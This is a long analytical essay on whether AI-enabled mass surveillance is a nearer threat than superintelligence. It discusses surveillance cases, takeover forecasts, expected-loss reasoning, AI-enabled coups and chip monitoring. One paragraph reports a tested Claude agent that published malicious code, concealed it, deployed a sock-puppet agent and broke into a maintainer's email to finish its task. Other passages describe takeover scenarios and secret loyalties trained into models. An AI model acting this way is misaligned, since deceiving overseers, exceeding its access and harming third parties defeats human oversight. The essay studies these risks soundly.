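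Much surveillance doesn't need a language model, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits would not have affected Mobile Fortify's face searches, plate readers or many of the rules in Xinjiang.

Company limits matter most for work that stronger models do noticeably better, such as reasoning about a person from years of messy text. In the Netflix experiment, for example, GPT-5 identified far more customers than Claude 4.5 did. If every leading company refused, an agency would have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. That would take about a year if the best open models were a year behind the best closed ones, or less if the agency trained an open model for its particular task. A refusal by Anthropic alone delays the Pentagon much less, because eight other suppliers are already under contract.

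Even a short delay could be useful if Congress used it to legislate on data purchases. A company's terms apply only to its own product, and its next chief executive could drop them. A law against buying Americans' location records without a warrant would bind an agency whether it analysed the records with Claude, an open-weight model or a spreadsheet.

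## Is this threat nearer than superintelligence?

Congress could stop federal agencies from buying location data with a short bill. Superintelligence is harder to legislate against, because it doesn't exist yet and the people who fear it disagree about what would make it safe. Partly for this reason, many people see mass surveillance as the nearer threat. Their argument has five premises:

1. Governments already have the tools.
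2. They could use them on far more people without any scientific breakthrough.
3. The tools have already harmed people.
4. The checks on governments are weak.
5. Superintelligence will come later, or is less certain to come at all.

The premises about surveillance are mostly true. A false match helped put Angela Lipps in jail, and lists from a computer platform helped officials in Xinjiang fill the camps. Governments can read license plates, match faces and profile people from their writing with existing tools, although the best models still struggle to find both when and where something happened in a video.

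Checks on surveillance are weak even in some democracies. In 2015, for example, the US Congress banned the bulk collection of Americans' records under foreign intelligence law, but agencies can now buy similar records from data brokers, according to *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* by EPIC, an American privacy group. Sania and colleagues compared six systems, including Flock's plate readers, London's face recognition vans and the Xinjiang platform. They expected the features that help authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found them in both. The harm these systems do can still differ, since a Londoner can take the police to court.

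### Who makes the argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control of them. If AI is like that, they argue, mass surveillance, inequality, job losses and similar harms become "far more important" than catastrophes such as an AI takeover. They don't deny that a takeover would be worse than surveillance if it happened. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

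Their essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against people's intentions and does enormous harm, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk might really be zero and research could show that. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and more measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different because it depends mostly on events that have not happened yet. A speculative risk can be large or small, and astronomers were right to keep measuring YR4.

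The AI Now Institute, a New York research group, also puts present harms first and stresses the power that AI gives to large companies and the state. Just after President Trump urged the United Nations to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", Sinha (2026) argued in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such terms misdirect public concern and derail policy.

Others make only part of the argument. In TechRadar's *'Mass surveillance isn’t just viable, it already happens'*, published in 2026, the AI ethicist James Wilson says that each state simply chooses whether to carry out mass surveillance. Jeff Watkins, who advises organisations on AI, warns of a "suspicion by default" society in which software misidentifies people going about their lives. Both support the premises about existing tools and harms, but neither compares surveillance with superintelligence. Wilson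 does compare humanoid robots with swarms of armed drones, and the drones worry him more.

### Sooner, more certain or more deserving of effort

People who call surveillance "nearer" may mean that it will come sooner, that it is more certain, or that it deserves more effort now. The premises support these claims to different degrees.

| Meaning of "nearer" | Premises that support it | What else the claim needs |
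|---|---|---|
| Sooner | The tools exist and have harmed people | Only that superintelligence has not arrived |
| More certain | The same two, and no breakthrough is needed | Only that superintelligence is not certain to do harm |
| More deserving of effort now | All five | How bad each threat is, how long the damage lasts, and what extra effort would achieve |

Surveillance is clearly the nearer threat, but this compares harm that has already begun with the worst case for superintelligence, which is a forecast. The worst case for surveillance in a democracy, in which software reads everyone's messages and the government punishes its critics, is also a forecast.

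AI systems that act against people's wishes have also begun to cause trouble. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that a Claude agent under test by the UK's AI Security Institute posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its task. When a maintainer of the code got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as a user to argue for the change, and broke into the maintainer's email. Surveillance has done far more harm in Xinjiang alone, so a comparison of present harms still supports the argument that surveillance is the nearer threat.

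The threat that arrives first isn't always the one to work on first. Suppose one danger will arrive in three years and takes three years to prepare for, while another is already here and a law could reduce it in any year. Work on the later danger has to start today. But people suffer while surveillance goes unaddressed, and agencies keep the records they collect in the meantime. ICE, for example, keeps its face scans for 15 years.

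### How much later is superintelligence?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth. He says an ordinary person, or even the US president, could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*).

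A week later, Christiano told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies do not slow down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the risk of a takeover within three years near 50% if the companies take no proactive steps.

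A steady risk of 10% a year comes to 27% over three years (1 − 0.9³). A 50% risk over three years would require an average of about 21% a year. The 10% and 50% figures are compatible, because Christiano also said that the one-year risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. But both figures are one expert's judgement, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano was speaking for himself and admitted that few people share his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now.

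One of his reasons is that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. One result from that November was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. A mathematician at Anthropic found the proof with Claude, and a computer has checked it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists several other advances from the same ten days, but adds that people still set the agenda, suggest the first strategies and interpret the results.

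The other reason is that AI may be speeding up its own development. METR, a research group that measures what AI can do, found that Anthropic's models have improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If the rate exactly doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI's extra help, so that help made progress about two-thirds faster (2/1.2 = 1.67). Smith (2026) cautions in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that METR relied on Anthropic's own measure of ability and on data that outsiders can't see.

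Smith also summarises Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics because a machine can check many of the answers in both, which lets developers give a model thousands of rounds of practice. Patel expects AI to improve at research as suddenly as it did at mathematics. In 2023 it could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and it has since taken 88 hours to solve a problem that carried a million-dollar prize.

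The recent record of AI forecasts should also make people careful about calling superintelligence remote. In 2022, a group of proven forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). AI achieved that score in July 2025. A single miss proves little, since about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen. But a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected fast progress, has also held up surprisingly well.

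In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that sceptics, including himself, used to say they would change their minds and worry when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites together, or when AI solved the most famous problems in mathematics. He argues that this has now happened, and that people who now ask for a further feat are moving the goalposts.

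### What sceptics say after these results

Few informed sceptics still deny that AI is improving quickly. They mainly argue that using AI to help research better AI will not create strong enough feedback to cause a sudden leap. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

A simplified version shows what this means. Suppose each step of progress makes AI good enough to produce a further *r* steps, each of those produces *r* more, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the total is

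$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

The process sustains itself only if *r* reaches 1, at which point the total number of steps grows without limit. Naam estimates that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2. Each initial step would then lead to a total of 1.11 to 1.25 steps, including itself, which is useful but far from an explosion.

Naam published this in September, and also argued that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's November report contradicts this, at least for Anthropic. It doesn't refute his argument about feedback, because a process can speed up by two-thirds without becoming a runaway one. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith describes, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each advance requires more resources than the last. They conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam admits that he could be wrong,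 because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Williams, writing after the Riemann proof, is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but finds none of their arguments decisive. He thinks the strongest ones cast doubt on how fast and how far AI will advance, without disputing the direction. Smith suspects the dispute matters less than people think, because he expects AI to be far better than humans at most or all things before long, even without an intelligence explosion.

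Narayanan's scepticism concerns what happens outside the laboratory, and he was still defending it in October 2026 on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor allow for sudden improvements in AI methods but expect products, habits and institutions to change slowly. On this view, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little help in predicting when an AI could run a hospital or a government. The distinction is reasonable, and they made it before the results came in, so they are not changing their standard in response. It is weaker for AI research itself, because a company that builds a better model can use it the same day.

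The essay also argues that organisations test a system on less critical work before they trust it with important decisions. But ICE used Mobile Fortify on the street before finishing the tests. A hospital that buys bad software may lose patients and face lawsuits, but when an agency makes a mistake, most of the harm falls on the people it stops. If governments adopt AI this carelessly, Narayanan and Kapoor have more reason to worry about surveillance and less reason to feel safe from a takeover.

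Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, distrusts the forecasts. In The Maybe's podcast *Beware the AI Prophets*, she argues that a powerful person's prediction is really a command, and that it comes true if enough people obey. An executive who says that AI will soon do your job may well be trying to sell AI. The criticism fits Christiano less well, because he wants his warning to persuade companies to slow down, which would keep it from coming true.

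Given these results, superintelligence still looks further off and less certain than mass surveillance. But several informed people think it could arrive within a few years, and the sceptics' best arguments suggest that it will take longer, without ruling it out. People who argue that surveillance is the nearer threat can therefore no longer assume that superintelligence is decades away.

### An expected-loss comparison

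A simple calculation shows what else the choice depends on. It estimates how much harm one extra unit of effort, say $100 million, would prevent:

$$\text{harm prevented} = p \times s \times y \times f$$

Here *p* is the probability that the harm happens in the next ten years, *s* is its severity per year, *y* is the number of years it lasts, and *f* is the share of the expected harm that the extra effort removes. All the numbers below are invented. One unit of harm is a year of abusive mass surveillance in a large country.

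Suppose mass surveillance with existing AI tools has a 90% chance of happening, would do 1 unit of harm a year and would last 20 years. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1 × 20 = 18 units. If extra effort removes 1% of that, it prevents 0.18 units of harm. Suppose an AI takeover has a 10% chance of happening, would do 100 units of harm a year and would last 50 years. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 × 50 = 500 units. If the same effort removes only 0.1% of that, because nobody is sure what works, it prevents 0.5 units. In this example, the effort prevents more harm when it is directed at a takeover.

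Each row below changes one number in that example.

| Change | Surveillance: harm prevented | Takeover: harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | **0.50** |
| Takeover has a 1% chance, not 10% | **0.18** | 0.05 |
| Takeover does 20 units of harm a year, not 100 | **0.18** | 0.10 |
| Surveillance lasts 100 years, not 20 | **0.90** | 0.50 |
| Effort removes 0.01% of the takeover loss, not 0.1% | **0.18** | 0.05 |

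Every change puts surveillance first, but only because the example started with takeover ahead. Someone who starts from any other row could reverse the ranking just as easily.

Evidence that surveillance is already happening strengthens the argument only slightly, because raising the probability of surveillance from 90% to 100% would increase the expected loss by only a ninth. Informed people disagree by a factor of ten or more about the probability of a takeover by a superintelligence, so the result depends much more on that estimate.

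Severity and reversibility are usually reasons to prioritise preventing an AI takeover over limiting surveillance. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, and people who had lost control of the world would have few ways to get it back. A new government can repeal a surveillance law and delete the files, and East Germany's secret police lost power after forty years. The difference in reversibility would shrink if AI helped authoritarian governments last much longer.

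The hardest thing to estimate is how much extra effort would achieve. A ban on warrantless data purchases is well understood, but Congress has already failed to pass one, so another year of campaigning might achieve a great deal or nothing. As for superintelligence, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. He also makes a more concrete proposal, to make AI companies secure enough that nobody can steal their models and methods. Constantin reports that Christiano thinks this would take months, possibly six to twelve. Someone who thinks a takeover is less likely than surveillance could still decide that the next $100 million would be better spent on this work.

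Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but nobody has comparable data or an exact model for an AI takeover. Estimates therefore vary by orders of magnitude. People also value the outcomes differently. Anyone who treats human extinction as an infinite loss would have to spend everything on preventing it, however small the probability, and nothing on preventing mass surveillance.

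The table supports their objection, since a tenfold change in one guess reverses the result. Setting a budget this way would be a mistake. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on it, and the calculation at least shows which guess that decision depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather begin with "no regret" policies that help however AI turns out, such as protecting whistleblowers, requiring developers of high-stakes AI to be more open, and hiring more technical experts into government.

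### Do databases and subpoenas already do the harm?

Some critics accept that mass surveillance already exists but doubt that AI contributes much to it. According to Silicon Canals' *AI isn't the surveillance threat. Spreadsheets and subpoenas are*, the FBI can already watch millions of Americans with commercial data, phone and financial records, and help from other agencies. Silicon Canals' *The real US surveillance threat isn't AI* says that drawing on thousands of data streams at once requires no machine learning.

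This objection has some historical support. The National Security Agency collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk long before today's language models. The records listed the numbers at each end of a call and when it began and ended, but not what anyone said. Even this metadata was revealing. Michael Hayden, a former head of the agency, said that "we kill people based on metadata", a comment that Just Security connects with drone strikes.

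If the critics are right, there is even more reason to believe that the tools exist and that no breakthrough is needed. But surveillance then looks much less like a danger of AI, and limits on AI would do little to reduce it. The five steps of a surveillance system show where the critics are right.

| Step | Where AI changes the outcome | Where it changes little |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Reading number plates from passing traffic | Records from phones, bank cards and apps |
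| Identify | Faces in a crowd and posts under false names | Bank cards and national identity numbers |
| Link | Details buried in free text | Tables that share a phone or identity number |
| Rank | Opinions in messages and actions in video | Fixed rules, such as flagging anyone who has been abroad "too long" |
| Act | Automatic penalties for minor offences | Home visits, arrests and detention |

Individual cases also differ in how much they depended on AI. A simple database query could have found the phone calls that put Ms. T on the Aksu list, and the arrest quotas, home visits and camps in Xinjiang did not depend on AI. In Moscow, by contrast, police could hardly have picked protesters out of the metro crowds without face recognition. Detectives in Fargo, more than a thousand kilometres from Lipps's home, would probably never have noticed her if software had not matched her photo.

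AI makes the greatest difference when a government doesn't yet know whom it is looking for. Phone records show that one person called twenty others, but not whether she was organising a strike or a party. Schneier's *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023) describes how software that analyses the content of conversations could distinguish between the two. The software could search for someone who gives similar instructions to a group of people, then for everyone they pass those instructions to. This would map an organisation that has no membership list, which a subpoena for one person's records can't do.

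AI can also change who takes responsibility. Tech Policy Press' *The AI State Is a Surveillance State* calls AI "less a technology than an excuse", because officials can do what they already wanted and blame the algorithm. The excuse would work with any computer, and officers in Xinjiang accepted it for rules that needed no AI. But it is more convincing when nobody can explain how the software reached its answer, whereas a person flagged by a written rule can at least dispute whether she broke it.

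The databases and the AI also make each other more useful, so it is often impossible to say which one caused the harm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that AI amplifies surveillance by making personal data easier to process. AI can do this only if there is data to process, and much of that data would go unread without AI, as the US Army's files did.

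## Do the two threats compete for attention, or does one feed the other?

People who fear surveillance and people who fear superintelligence want help from the same lawmakers, funders and journalists. In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that talk of human extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already does, and that this suits technology companies. An editorial in Nature the same year urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday and deal with present risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the editorial, asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

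### What the headline experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Two experiments took place in the United States, and the third was split between the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's survival, a second read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone similar across the news items.

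Reading about catastrophe led people to rate AI's capacity to cause one about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale. It did not consistently make them less concerned about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which they thought AI was more likely to cause than a catastrophe.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Hoes also seems unlikely to favour the doomsayers, since she called their scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, according to *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*.

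The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because participants rated each risk separately and could give both a high score, while a committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. Editors also choose what to print, and years of coverage may distract readers even if five headlines don't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are still an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap".

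The legislative record gives little support to the claim that concern about superintelligence distracts lawmakers from surveillance. The EU's AI Act restricts live face recognition by police and also makes developers of the most powerful general models assess large-scale risks, including loss of control. In the United States, the Biden administration opposed the bill to stop agencies from buying data without a warrant, saying it would harm intelligence and police work.

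Whether the two threats compete for money is harder to judge. A grant for research on AI takeover takes money from privacy groups only if the foundation would otherwise have funded them. People who campaign about the risk of extinction from AI may even benefit from talking about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

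### Rulers who need fewer people

The two threats may also be connected. A dictator needs people to carry out orders and, eventually, a successor. Surveillance and advanced AI together could reduce both needs.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the first in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems did their work, a head of state or a company executive could replace them with systems loyal to one person. Someone could also train a secret loyalty into a model that others then install throughout the government and the army. The danger is greatest if only a few people have access to the most capable systems.

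Surveillance would help the plotters find the officers and organisers most likely to resist, and detain them early. A coup of this kind could also lead to the takeover that Christiano fears. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and would have few people left to control it.

The economist Bryan Caplan examined succession in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. In a summary on Econlib (2005), he noted that the worst totalitarian regimes had been short-lived. Killing inside the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let China return to something like normal life after Mao. Caplan asked whether this was inherent in such regimes or just luck. A regime lasts if each leader picks a successor who still believes in it. But while freer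 countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may destroy their faith. Caplan therefore feared any technology that solves the succession problem, and any movement towards a world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from.

Surveillance solves only part of this problem. A ruler could use it to identify doubters in the inner circle, but forty years of Stasi surveillance did not give East Germany's ageing leaders good successors. Advanced AI might do more, such as continuing to enforce a founder's instructions after the founder's death. Caplan himself was not very alarmed by the argument. When the book came out, he wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause.

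Put together, these arguments describe a route from today's surveillance to a lasting dictatorship, under people or under AI:

1. A government builds searchable records of most of the population.
2. It lets AI decide whom to investigate and punish.
3. Machines replace most of the people who carry out those decisions.
4. A small group, or the AI itself, takes control of the machines.
5. Nobody inside or outside the country can remove the new rulers.

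Xinjiang's police have taken the first step and part of the second. The third step is the least plausible with existing technology, because the campaign in Xinjiang needed about 300,000 officers and visiting officials. If rulers still need that many people, a coup can fail because those people refuse to take part. *Stable totalitarianism* ranks the problem below its highest priorities because the route involves several unlikely steps. If each of the last four steps had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 6%, which is low but not negligible for a dictatorship that might never end.

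A ready-made surveillance network would be more useful to human plotters, or to an AI only slightly stronger than the people trying to stop it, than to a superintelligence. An AI that could defeat every army could presumably break into phones and cameras without a government's help.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how AI could cause human extinction, or a decline from which humanity can't recover, without a dictator or a superintelligence. In this "accumulative" account of existential risk, many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock that they could once have survived brings them down. Most accounts of existential risk from AI instead involve one decisive event, such as a takeover.

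Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights have worn away trust. Governments increase surveillance, people resist, and governments respond by increasing it further. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that have lost their citizens' trust can't restore order or work together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

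The claim of "never recover" is the weakest part of the story. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere than that it can be permanent, since the world economy had regained its pre-pandemic size by the end of 2021. Surveillance is also only one of five harms in the story, and the cyberattack could happen without it. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a country whose people distrust the government will cope worse with any emergency, including one caused by advanced AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harms of existing AI can magnify other existential risks.

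### A camera round every neck

Some proposals for preventing catastrophe would require far more surveillance than any government carries out now. Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Police could not catch every would-be bomber in time, and a few would be enough to destroy many cities. He hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventive policing or global government. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade.

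To illustrate the policing, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears round the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in several directions, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the AI detects something suspicious, an officer watches the recording and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Bostrom suggests the system might cost about $140 per person per year. Patel estimates that analysing one camera's still pictures costs $315 a year, so Bostrom's figure is no longer far-fetched, although a tag would have several cameras and the system would need staff.

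Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If police intercepted 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. Bostrom also expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To stay within that ratio while catching every plotter, the system could wrongly flag at most one person in 10,000, and at that rate it would still jail 800,000 innocent people.

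Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". But he does argue that governments that wait for a clear threat could act too late, because the system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to turn the key. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use and showing officials only the information they need.

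Critics doubt that such a system would make people safer. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, but Ćirković warns in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that oppressive surveillance could create more of them. He names the effect after a character in a Chinese novel who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but Bostrom's plan can tolerate very few additional attackers. If surveillance doubled their number, the eight who got through would become sixteen. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones.

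Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would decide what humanity needs protection from. They fear that a global security elite would pursue the interests of powerful states in humanity's name. Independent approval of each search would not settle that question, because somebody would still have to choose the approvers and decide which activities to suppress.

### Watching chips instead of people

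A government that fears superintelligence doesn't need to put its population under surveillance. Developers train the most capable AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. Inspectors could register the chips, check where they are, and require companies to report large training runs. Kasirzadeh recommends similar international monitoring for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear weapons controls. It would intrude on a few companies and their staff, but it wouldn't show inspectors where members of the public go.

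Bostrom suggests similar starting points for biology, such as tracking key materials, monitoring scientists in some laboratories and checking who buys equipment. These measures are targeted surveillance because they apply to people who do certain work. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and might work only for a time.

Monitoring AI chips may become less effective as training methods improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, and the number falls by two-thirds every year. After five years, about 400 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have to watch thousands of ordinary businesses and universities. Once someone publishes a dangerous model, stopping people from running it could mean inspecting their computers. Monitoring chips is a good way to gain time, but it can turn into monitoring people unless governments set a limit in advance.

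### Shared remedies and hard choices

Several measures would reduce both dangers.

| Measure | Use against abusive surveillance | Use against a coup or AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Logs that users can't alter and outsiders check | Catching an officer who tracks a former girlfriend | Catching an AI agent, or an executive, that misuses a model |
| An independent body that can stop a system | Delaying a tool like Mobile Fortify until someone has tested it | Delaying a model that fails safety tests |
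| Limits on government use of AI | Requiring a warrant to analyse purchased location data | Keeping officials who can refuse an unlawful order |
| Strong computer security | Protecting files on millions of people | Preventing the theft of a powerful model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Helping people like Pyle, who exposed the US Army's files | Helping staff who discover a secret loyalty in a model |

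A log prevents little if nobody reads it. An oversight body that can only give advice can't delay a launch, and one that the president can dismiss would do little to stop a coup led by the president.

Some measures reduce one danger but worsen the other. An AI company could read its users' conversations to catch someone designing a virus. The same records would include a nurse's questions about her illness and her politics, and a government could demand them. Automatic checks and quick deletion would expose less of this information, but would also make it harder to notice someone who spreads a dangerous project over many months.

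There is a similar tradeoff with open-weight models. Banning companies from publishing the most powerful ones would make it harder for terrorists to use them and for a surveillance agency to escape a company's restrictions. But it would also leave the strongest AI with a few companies and the governments that control them, which Davidson and colleagues describe as one of the conditions for a coup.

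If a country had a single, government-run project to build advanced AI, the project's managers could slow down for safety without losing a race to a domestic rival. But they might also have sole access to AI capable of replacing the soldiers and officials who could refuse to help them seize power.
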